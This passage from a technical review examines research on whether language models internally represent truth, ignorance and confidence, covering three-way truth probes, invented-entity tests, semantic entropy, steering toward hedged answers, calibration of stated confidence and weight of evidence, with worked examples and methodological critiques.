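Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reject three assumptions behind this work:

- Truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one axis, so whatever isn't true counts as false.
- Labels that are right about the world are also right about what the model has learned. A map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but the model may never have read about Bissau.
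- The information sits at the last token, usually the full stop.

They instead sort a claim φ into three classes by how much support the model's knowledge *K* gives it, with thresholds ζ and ξ:

$$\text{true}: P(\varphi \mid K) \ge \zeta$$

$$\text{false}: P(\neg\varphi \mid K) \ge \xi$$

$$\text{neither}: P(\varphi \mid K) < \zeta \ \text{ and } \ P(\neg\varphi \mid K) < \xi$$

This definition is compatible with a single scale. If the two probabilities add up to 1 and both thresholds are 0.9, "neither" covers the range between 0.1 and 0.9. If models use a single scale, hidden states for unknown claims should lie between those for true and false claims. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make the stronger claim that models encode a third kind of signal.

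To test this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed claims that no model could have learned. Because developers rarely disclose their full training text, the researchers invented towns, countries, medicines, diseases and nouns. They used a program that learned which letters tend to follow which in real names and generated new ones, then discarded any that turned out to exist. They kept 219 of 500 invented city names. The resulting claims include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." Such claims make up 6,252 of the 22,655 statements in the three collections, which cover cities, medicines and word meanings.

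Their probe combines three linear classifiers, which each separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. Training starts with whole sentences, without marking which tokens matter. The method then selects the highest-scoring tokens, but only from the ending that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a final classifier to separate them from all other tokens. The probe converts the three scores into probabilities and lists every label it can't rule out. It is calibrated on held-out statements so that the list should include the right label at least 90 per cent of the time. The probe gives an answer only if the list contains exactly one label, and otherwise abstains.

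Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average scores below are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They cover every statement, including those on which the probe would abstain.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
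| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

They also let the older two-way probes abstain, and counted each abstention as "neither". If those probes tracked what a model knows, they should abstain on the invented names. Mostly they gave confident answers instead, as these results for the probe of Bürger and colleagues show:

| Model | Invented items | Labelled true (%) | Labelled false (%) | Labelled neither (%) |
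|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | cities | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | cities | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | words | 41 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | medicines | 6 | 7 | 87 |

The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 place the same kind of claim at opposite ends of the line, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale on which unknown claims fall in the middle. The medical Llama in the last row is an exception, and results for the other models mostly resemble those in the first three rows.

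The three-way probe had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included invented names and the two-way probes' data didn't. An ordinary three-way classifier that reads only the last token did about as well in the same comparison as the more elaborate method, although it transferred less well to new topics. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come simply from training on a third class.

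### The angle between "true" and "false"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions their classifiers found for "true" and "false". Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. They measured less negative cosines and concluded that true and false aren't opposite ends of one line.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each classifier also separates its class from "neither". Suppose the mean hidden states are (1, 0) for true claims, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 2) for unknown ones. True and false are then exact opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two means from each gives

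$$d_{\text{true}} = (1, 0) - (-0.5, 1) = (1.5, -1)$$

$$d_{\text{false}} = (-1, 0) - (0.5, 1) = (-1.5, -1)$$

and the cosine between these is −0.38. If the unknown claims had their mean at (0, 0), on the line between the others, it would be −1. So the angles are better evidence that unknown claims lie off the line than that true and false fail to lie on one. The training method may bring the two directions closer together as well. Both classifiers separate tokens at the end of a statement from earlier ones, so both directions could contain a component for position in the sentence.

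The steering experiment tested only the direction for "true". The researchers shifted the hidden state at the end of "The city of Riga is in" forwards and backwards along a direction. They then compared the change in log probability, Δ, for the right ending ("Latvia") with the change for a random ending of the same length:

$$\beta = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{right}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{right}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}})$$

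Suppose the forward and backward shifts change the right ending's log probability by +0.5 and −0.3, and the random ending's by +0.2 and −0.1. The two shifts' effects differ by 0.8 for the right ending and 0.3 for the random ending, so β is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Dividing β by the spread in the results that the comparison leaves unexplained makes it comparable across models.

At the higher of two steering strengths, the average effect was 0.439 for the direction from the three-way probe, 0.411 for that of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for Marks and Tegmark's. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the three-way probe to Bürger and colleagues' method. The control is also weak because it uses a random ending rather than a wrong country, so a direction that made all country names more likely could score well. The final measure ignores the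 sign of β, so a direction that made the right answer less likely would also count as having an effect. Nobody steered along the direction for "neither", so its role in the model's behaviour is unknown.

### Unfamiliar names and missing evidence

Unlike the claim about Riga, the claim about Staakess uses strange names, and the model has no evidence about it. A probe could learn to detect strange names without detecting whether the model has evidence. Transfer between topics doesn't rule this out, because all three collections use invented names. Restricting the search to the ending of the sentence doesn't rule it out either, because the ending "Marbate" is also invented.

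Research on known and unknown entities makes this explanation more likely. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features became active on known names, those of athletes, films, cities or songs about which the model could recall facts, and others became active on unknown names. Strengthening a feature for unknown names made the chat version decline questions about known people, and strengthening one for known names made it invent answers about unknown people.

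Familiarity with a name therefore affects whether a model says it doesn't know, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether the model knows a particular fact. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for a paper by him, it named one he hadn't written.

Four statements would separate unfamiliar names from missing evidence:

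| Statement | Names | Does the model's knowledge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | familiar | yes |
| Riga has an even number of street lamps | familiar | no |
| Every city in Marbate is in Marbate | invented | yes |
| Staakess is in Marbate | invented | no |

A signal of unfamiliarity should group the last two statements, while a signal of missing evidence should group the second with the fourth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only statements like the first and the fourth. They acknowledge that their invented names need further validation, and suggest facts from after a model's training as a more natural test.

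The fourth statement might not be a case of "neither" by their own definition. The world has about 200 countries, so someone who has never heard of Staakess could reasonably think it is probably not in any given country. Unless the threshold for "false" is above about 0.995, that base rate alone makes the claim count as false and its negation as true. Claims with two equally likely answers, like the one about street lamps, avoid this problem.

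### Unknown, contested and merely possible

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list contested and underspecified claims alongside claims about unknown entities as examples of what a two-way probe can't represent. Their experiment covers only the last group, and there is no reason to assume that a model stores all three in the same way. Each of these claims could deserve a probability of about one half:

| Claim | Why it is uncertain | What would help |
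|---|---|---|
| Staakess has more than 50,000 people | no evidence either way | almost any report about the town |
| Richard III had his nephews killed | substantial evidence on both sides | a decisive new document |
| This fair coin will land heads | a matter of chance | waiting for the toss |
| The toy is in box B, not box C | the story leaves both boxes open | looking in a box |

A single number can't distinguish these cases. Two numbers, one for the evidence supporting a claim and one for the evidence against it, could at least distinguish the claim about Staakess, which has almost no evidence either way, from the claim about Richard III, which has plenty on both sides. An experimenter could test for this difference by adding one sentence of new evidence. A report about the population of Staakess should change the model's state a good deal, whereas one more historian's opinion about Richard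 III should change it very little.

The claim about the toy is uncertain because the story in the prompt leaves it open, as with the undetermined facts in TextWorld, and not because of gaps in training. A direction for "neither" that tracked only parametric knowledge could miss this uncertainty. Modal difference vectors wouldn't help, because they sort events by plausibility, and the toy could plausibly be in either box.

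### Truth probes on new tasks

The more a direction depends on the task, the less it looks like a general record of what the model represents as true. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using seven sets of questions that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The probes predicted whether the model's own answer was right, not whether a statement it read was true.

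Probes transferred well between similar collections of factual questions, but mostly badly between other tasks. Even when probes were trained on six collections at once, their performance dropped substantially on the seventh. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions, had a similarity above 0.7.

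"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine of 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. The training method could also make related directions look different. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, which Azizian and colleagues used, tilts a probe away from other features that happen to vary in its data. But the failures of transfer remain, and they matter more to anyone who wants to use such a probe.

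More encouragingly, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that more varied training data improved transfer (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*). In 2025 Bao and colleagues found that truth directions become consistent as models grow more capable, and that a probe trained on plain factual claims can also judge answers based on a supplied passage.

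### How context moves the directions

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (January 2026) examined what happens to the direction when a prompt supplies evidence. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, with or without an accompanying passage. They then subtracted the hidden state before the false response from the one before the true response and called the result a truth vector.

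The vectors with the passage and those without it were nearly at right angles to each other in early layers and became more similar in middle ones. In later layers the angle between them either levelled off or grew again. Adding a passage usually made the vectors longer in Llama 3.1 8B, but the results in the other models were mixed. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vectors furthest. In Llama's final layer, a contradicting passage turned them 18 degrees more than random Wikipedia text of the same length, while a passage that agreed with what the model had learned turned them 7 degrees less than the random text.

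However, the main measurements don't depend on which statements are true. For a true statement, the truth vector is the state for supporting it minus the state for refuting it. For a false statement, the subtraction runs the other way, both with the passage and without it. Changing a statement's label reverses both vectors, which leaves the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged:

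$$\cos(-\mathbf{u}, -\mathbf{v}) = \cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v})$$

The angles would have been the same if the researchers had labelled every statement at random. The experiment therefore shows that a passage changes how the model prepares to support or refute a claim, and that a contradicting passage changes it most. To show that the passage changes a representation of truth, the researchers would need to keep the instruction fixed and compare true statements with false ones.

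### What would count as reading a belief

Earlier truth probes lost roughly 20 per cent in accuracy on negated statements, according to Azizian and colleagues. Levinstein and Herrmann object more broadly that a probe trained on true and false statements will find anything that distinguishes the two sets, and many properties besides belief could do so. Marks and Tegmark accept part of this criticism, since their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Levinstein and Herrmann still treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question, because tracking what is true could help even a system that only predicts text.

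In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief. Bürger and colleagues answered the specific objection about negation, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adopted much of the wider list. From other work on testing probes they took a further requirement, *selectivity*: a probe shouldn't label a claim true or false when the model has no basis for either. Their probe compares with the original four criteria as follows:

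| Criterion | What it requires | Result for the three-way probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about things the model could be expected to know | High on simple statements |
| Uniformity | The same state works across topics | Correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 on new topics |
| Use | The model's behaviour depends on the state | Some effect for "true", untested for "neither" |
| Coherence | The states for logically related claims fit together | Left for future work |

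People's beliefs don't fully meet these standards either, so it makes sense to treat the standards as matters of degree. Accuracy is a further problem because a belief can be false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise others for using labels that reflect human knowledge, but they label their own statements about real cities and medicines the same way. Some of the probe's apparent errors on medicines may be cases where the model hasn't learned what the medicine treats.

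Coherence would be an especially useful test of "neither", because ignorance doesn't combine the way truth and falsehood do. Suppose a toy is in box A, B or C, and nobody has looked. "It is in A", "It is in B" and "It isn't in A" are all undetermined. "It is in A or B" is also undetermined, but "It is in A or it isn't in A" is certainly true. Since both "or" sentences join two undetermined claims, a model can't work out their status from the labels "true", "false" and "neither" alone. It also has to keep track of which situations remain open. A probe that really detects missing evidence should therefore label "Staakess is in Marbate" as neither and "Staakess is in Marbate or it isn't" as true, even though the names are equally strange in both.

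## Whether confidence in words follows confidence inside

A model could have far better evidence for "Riga is in Latvia" than for "Staakess is in Marbate" and still state both as plain facts. To test how closely hedges and stated percentages follow a model's internal confidence, researchers have to measure that confidence without relying on the model's own reports of it. They use token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and probes. These measures often give different results, so the choice of measure affects the conclusion.

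### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities mix doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording. Asked for the 29th largest city in England, a model might divide its probability between "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" without being in any doubt about the city. *Semantic entropy* ignores such differences. The experimenter samples several answers to one question, groups the answers that imply each other, and computes

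$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning *c*. Suppose ten sampled answers fall into three meanings:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bournemouth | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Reading | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Norwich | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30.

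A low value means only that the answers agree. A model that names the same wrong city ten times scores 0, and so does a model that says "I don't know" ten times, even though it is openly uncertain.

### A direction for verbal uncertainty

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy with how uncertain a model's answers sound. They define the *verbal uncertainty* of an answer as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, they had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, score each sampled answer, then averaged the scores for each question.

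To find a direction, Ji and colleagues took the questions with the highest and lowest scores and recorded the hidden state at each question's last token, before the model began to answer. They subtracted the mean state for the confidently answered questions from the mean state for the others, and scaled the difference to length 1. They did this at each layer of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three collections of short factual questions. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from different collections were very similar.

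Adding the direction to the hidden states at every token made the answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed from TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two collections. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because Qwen's hidden states have larger norms and a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less.

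The direction may include more than a tendency to hedge. Models mostly hedge on hard questions about obscure people and places, so the difference in means could also reflect how hard the question is or how unfamiliar the names are. Ferrando and colleagues made a model decline questions by strengthening a feature for unknown names, and in this steering test that effect would look much like an increased tendency to hedge.

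In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. These figures are low partly because repeated refusals sound very uncertain but have almost no semantic entropy, which Ji and colleagues recognise as an artefact. Llama refused 5.4, 9.1 and 42.8 per cent of the questions respectively, so the correlation was lowest where refusals were most common. Mistral and Qwen show the same order. The confidently worded answers that change from one sample to the next are a real mismatch, and many of them are wrong.

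Using both measures predicted wrong answers somewhat better than using semantic entropy alone. For Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA and from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA.

### Gains and costs of adding doubt

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to correct overconfident answers. When a detector built on the two measures flags a likely hallucination, meaning a false claim presented as fact, their method adds the direction to the hidden states with strength

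$$\alpha = \min\big(\max(\mathrm{SU} - \mathrm{VU},\ 0),\ \alpha_{\max}\big).$$

SU is the semantic entropy rescaled from 0 to 1, and VU is the verbal uncertainty. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.3, the strength is 0.5, unless the maximum is lower. If SU is 0.2 and VU is 0.6, the strength is 0, because the method only adds doubt.

Averaged over the three collections, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Response | Before (%) | After (%) |
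|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confidently worded | 32.4 | 22.3 |
| Wrong but hedged | about 0 | 3.4 |
| Refused | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4 points of that became hedged answers. The other 6.7 points became refusals, as did 2.1 points of correct answers. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from answering less often. In Llama 3.1 70B, confident hallucinations fell from 29.7 to 23.5 per cent, and more than half of that drop became hedged wrong answers. Refusals rose from 6.1 to 10.1 per cent.

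Random vectors also helped when the detector triggered them. On TriviaQA, they reduced the smaller Llama's confident hallucinations from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, close to the uncertainty direction's 19.0 per cent. The uncertainty direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where it reduced the rate from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent for random vectors. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing the model at the right moment, regardless of the vector used.

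### Accuracy and stated confidence

Models can also state their confidence as a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one for how likely the model is to answer correctly and one for its stated confidence. For accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. The probe's input was the hidden state at the end of a prompt requesting only an answer. For stated confidence, they prompted the model to rate its chance of success from 0 to 100 without solving the problem.

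Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, and the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when stating their confidence.

Two probes can give the same scores even when their directions are orthogonal, so nearly orthogonal directions don't establish that a model's stated confidence varies independently of its internal confidence. Suppose the hidden states for three questions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A probe that reads only the first number has the direction (1, 0), and a probe that reads only the second has the direction (0, 1). These directions are orthogonal, yet both probes score the questions 1, 2 and 3.

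The angle also depends on how researchers compute the directions. Using differences in means on the rating prompt, Miao and Ungar found a cosine of 0.26 at layer 21 of the same model, far higher than random directions would give. The models' behaviour is more direct evidence of a mismatch. Qwen's expected calibration error on maths problems was 36.0 percentage points. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

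When Miao and Ungar requested both a rating and a solution in a single prompt, the cosine between the difference-in-means directions fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But they requested the rating first and read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore shows that the form of the request matters, but it doesn't show that written reasoning distorts confidence.

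Their steering results are clearer. On maths problems, steering Llama 3.1 8B along the confidence direction changed its average stated confidence from 45.3 per cent to as little as 18.2 or as much as 85.8. They then chose a steering strength for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. This reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

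The procedure gives users better confidence numbers, but the probe estimates accuracy, and the procedure then pushes the model to repeat that estimate. Printing the probe's estimate directly would be simpler, but the main comparison doesn't include this option. The result shows that stated confidence can be corrected from outside the model, but leaves open whether the model could use the same information unaided.

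### Whether hidden states contain more than the output

The claim that models contain more information internally than they express also depends on what counts as output. A probe can easily outperform a badly calibrated percentage stated in the text, but token probabilities are output too, so the probe needs to be compared with them as well.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction from 50 questions by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state projected furthest along this direction. With Gemma 2 2B, this method was 66.5 per cent accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 44.4 per cent when they chose the option with the most probable text.

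The baseline in this comparison is weak. It scored the full text of each option without showing the model the alternatives, so a correct answer could score poorly because it was long or oddly worded. Wording matters much less when the prompt lists the options and the model only has to choose A, B, C or D. Without a multiple-choice baseline of this kind, the result can't show that the hidden states contain more than a better prompt would elicit.

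The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues reached 72.1 to 81.2 per cent on it with the direction and 28.7 to 39.5 per cent with the probability of the text. A model that has learned from human writing may give a popular error a high probability while representing it as false. However, correct answers to such questions often deny a misconception, so the direction could partly detect that style of answer.

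Comparisons with stronger baselines find smaller gains from hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to measures based on the output of a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. It rose by at most 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the baseline was already near the maximum. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise of the experiment.

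Some probes may mostly detect which questions are hard. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five versions of Qwen2.5, with up to 7 billion parameters, to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, the probes usually worked from the first few layers. But in nine of eleven cases, a classifier that used only which words appeared in the question did at least as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe was useful.

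Hidden knowledge may matter more for obscure numbers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on the hidden states of language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters often estimated less common economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. Training on known values gives these estimators an advantage because they learn what range to expect. But this can't fully explain the result, since an estimator could also beat the written answers without any known values for the statistic in question.

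### Confidence and the decision to commit

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where a model's stated confidence comes from. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. Steering the hidden states at the line break just after the answer changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, which suggests that the model does not work out its confidence only when asked. Steering just before the rating worked best at later layers.

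In another test, the researchers took the hidden state at the line break in a run with a low-confidence answer and put it into a run with a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. These hidden states also predicted differences in ratings that token probabilities didn't explain. The results count against the wording account for numerical confidence, because the model seems to evaluate its answer before it processes the request for a rating.

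It is less clear what that evaluation tracks. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence with either a number or one of ten labels. The models later saw their answers again and either committed to showing them to a user or withheld them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a label scale of this kind, from "No chance" for probabilities up to 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9.

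Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUROC for commitment was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

A difference of this kind doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than likely correctness. Suppose a model commits whenever it is at least 70 per cent confident:

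| Answer | Confidence (%) | Correct | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 90 | yes | yes |
| Sydney | 80 | no | yes |
| Ottawa | 60 | yes | no |
| Geneva | 40 | no | no |

Both committed answers have higher confidence than both withheld ones, so the AUROC for commitment is 1. For correctness, the correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so the AUROC is 0.75. This gap arises even if the model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness.

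Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In labelled ratings from models that don't reason step by step, the remainder predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness at 0.49, about chance. He takes this to mean that stated confidence includes a component for readiness to commit. But the remainder could also come from repeated mistakes in self-assessment. A model that overestimates its accuracy on questions about films would state too much confidence and then commit too readily, even if both responses were based on its real estimate of that accuracy.

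In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect such a gap: the model makes the decision itself, whereas correctness depends on facts that the model may not represent. Steering provides stronger evidence that the confidence direction matters. After Kumaran removed its overlap with the direction for token probability, steering with the remainder still changed how often Gemma 4 withheld answers.

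Smaller models can be less consistent. Ghosh and colleagues asked their Qwen models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2,$$

so a model should answer if *p* is above two thirds. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed in 26.8 per cent of those. Rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Numbers that are nearly always above 90 carry little information, so this may show a weakness of the scale as much as a lack of stable confidence.

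Internal and stated confidence can diverge further during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged after a user's follow-up message. The probe's score rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for wrong answers that the model corrected, so it tracked persistence more than truth. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy didn't change. The probe result held on new questions for Qwen2.5 7B and had some support in Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold for four other models.

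### What "I think" signals

Words are harder than numbers to compare with internal confidence, because a model might use them consistently but in its own way. If "perhaps" always marked claims a model held with 85 per cent confidence, a user who knew this could rely on it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for such consistent meanings on 11 question sets.

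They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of newly sampled responses that didn't contradict it. The average over all sentences containing a marker, such as "I think", gave that marker's value. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8. They also calculated a value for sentences with no hedge. The table gives the average error when a marker's value from one set of questions predicts confidence on other questions, and the rank correlation of the markers' order between question sets:

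| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Order with plain sentences | Order without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In most of these models, though not Qwen3 1.7B, much of the apparent consistency comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A hedge fairly reliably signals lower confidence than a plain sentence, but whether "probably" signals more confidence than "I think" can depend on the topic. The values for different markers are also close together, which makes it harder for a reader to tell several levels of confidence apart.

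Liu and Cohan regard the changes between question sets as a failure to use markers reliably. That may be too strict, because people also use words such as "probable" differently in different contexts. The experiment has no human results on the same questions, so it can't show whether models vary more than people do. It does show that a fixed table translating each hedge into a percentage would mislead users.

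Such a table would also need to differ between languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of English, French, German, Chinese, Italian, Japanese and Hindi to interpret 560 expressions of confidence. Each person gave lower and upper limits for how likely the AI seemed to consider an answer correct. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain expressions than English, French and German speakers did. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones.

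GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, and only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings. The differences may therefore partly reflect the choice of expressions or a few people's ratings.

Terranova and colleagues also compared four measures of models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, then stated numbers. Calibration was generally better in English than in the other languages. Training base models to follow instructions improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers but worsened that of internal measures, although internal measures became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

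### Weight of evidence

Even perfect agreement between internal and stated confidence would leave out how firmly a model should hold an estimate. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another has landed heads 100 times in 200. An observer who starts with no preference among possible biases estimates the chance of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses as

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

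Both coins get an estimate of 0.5. Now each coin lands heads in 12 of 16 new tosses:

| Earlier tosses | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| 100 heads in 200 | 0.50 | 113/218 = 0.52 |

The *weight of evidence* is what separates the two cases. It also separates the claim about Staakess's population from the one about Richard III.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models keep track of this weight, using nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the models tosses as a written sequence or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. If π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new, they fitted

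$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa.$$

Here *a* measures how strongly the old evidence still affects the estimate, and *S* how strongly the new evidence does. With *m* new tosses, the old evidence is worth

$$w = m\frac{a}{S}$$

tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64, as it should be. If a model's values were 0.5 and 0.25, it would be treating those 64 tosses as if they were 32.

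Across all nine models, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when written as a sequence and 9 to 151 when summarized, although both forms contain the same relevant evidence. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 in either form. Their answers followed the written counts even when those counts were wrong.

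The way the estimate was requested could also change it. Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probability for heads responded strongly to a written sequence of tosses, with a slope of 0.74, but hardly at all to a stated rate for the coin, with a slope of 0.01. When researchers asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters relied mainly on summaries and stated rates, and in some cases their estimates barely followed the written sequences. Token probabilities and stated estimates can therefore differ because they depend on different parts of the prompt.

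Li and colleagues argue that these models store an answer without the evidence for it, and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the text. Their steering experiment seems to support this. They changed a model's estimate by adding the average difference between hidden states for sequences with 75 and 25 per cent heads. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the change disappeared after sixteen new tosses but remained after an unrelated passage of the same length. In Qwen3.8 27B, whose layers mostly carry information forward in a recurrent state, the change persisted.

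However, the vector may never have contained the weight of evidence. Subtracting activations for sequences that differ in their share of heads removes what the sequences have in common, including the number of tosses if their lengths match. An experimenter could look for a direction for weight by comparing long and short sequences with the same share of heads, then testing whether adding the difference makes the model's estimate change less in response to new tosses.

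Two medical claims can both be true even if one rests on many large trials and the other on a few case reports. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) collected 45,134 clinical claims and graded 20,611 of them on a four-level scale for strength of evidence. The study covered 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Linear estimators could recover the grade from the hidden state at the claim's last token, but the models' stated grades did not reliably reflect it.

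Such an estimator might learn that certain treatments or phrasings usually go with strong evidence, even if the model doesn't represent how much evidence there is. The coin test would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model represents the strength of evidence, adding one new trial to the prompt should shift its confidence more for a claim based on case reports than for one backed by many large trials.

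## How models treat claims that come with a source

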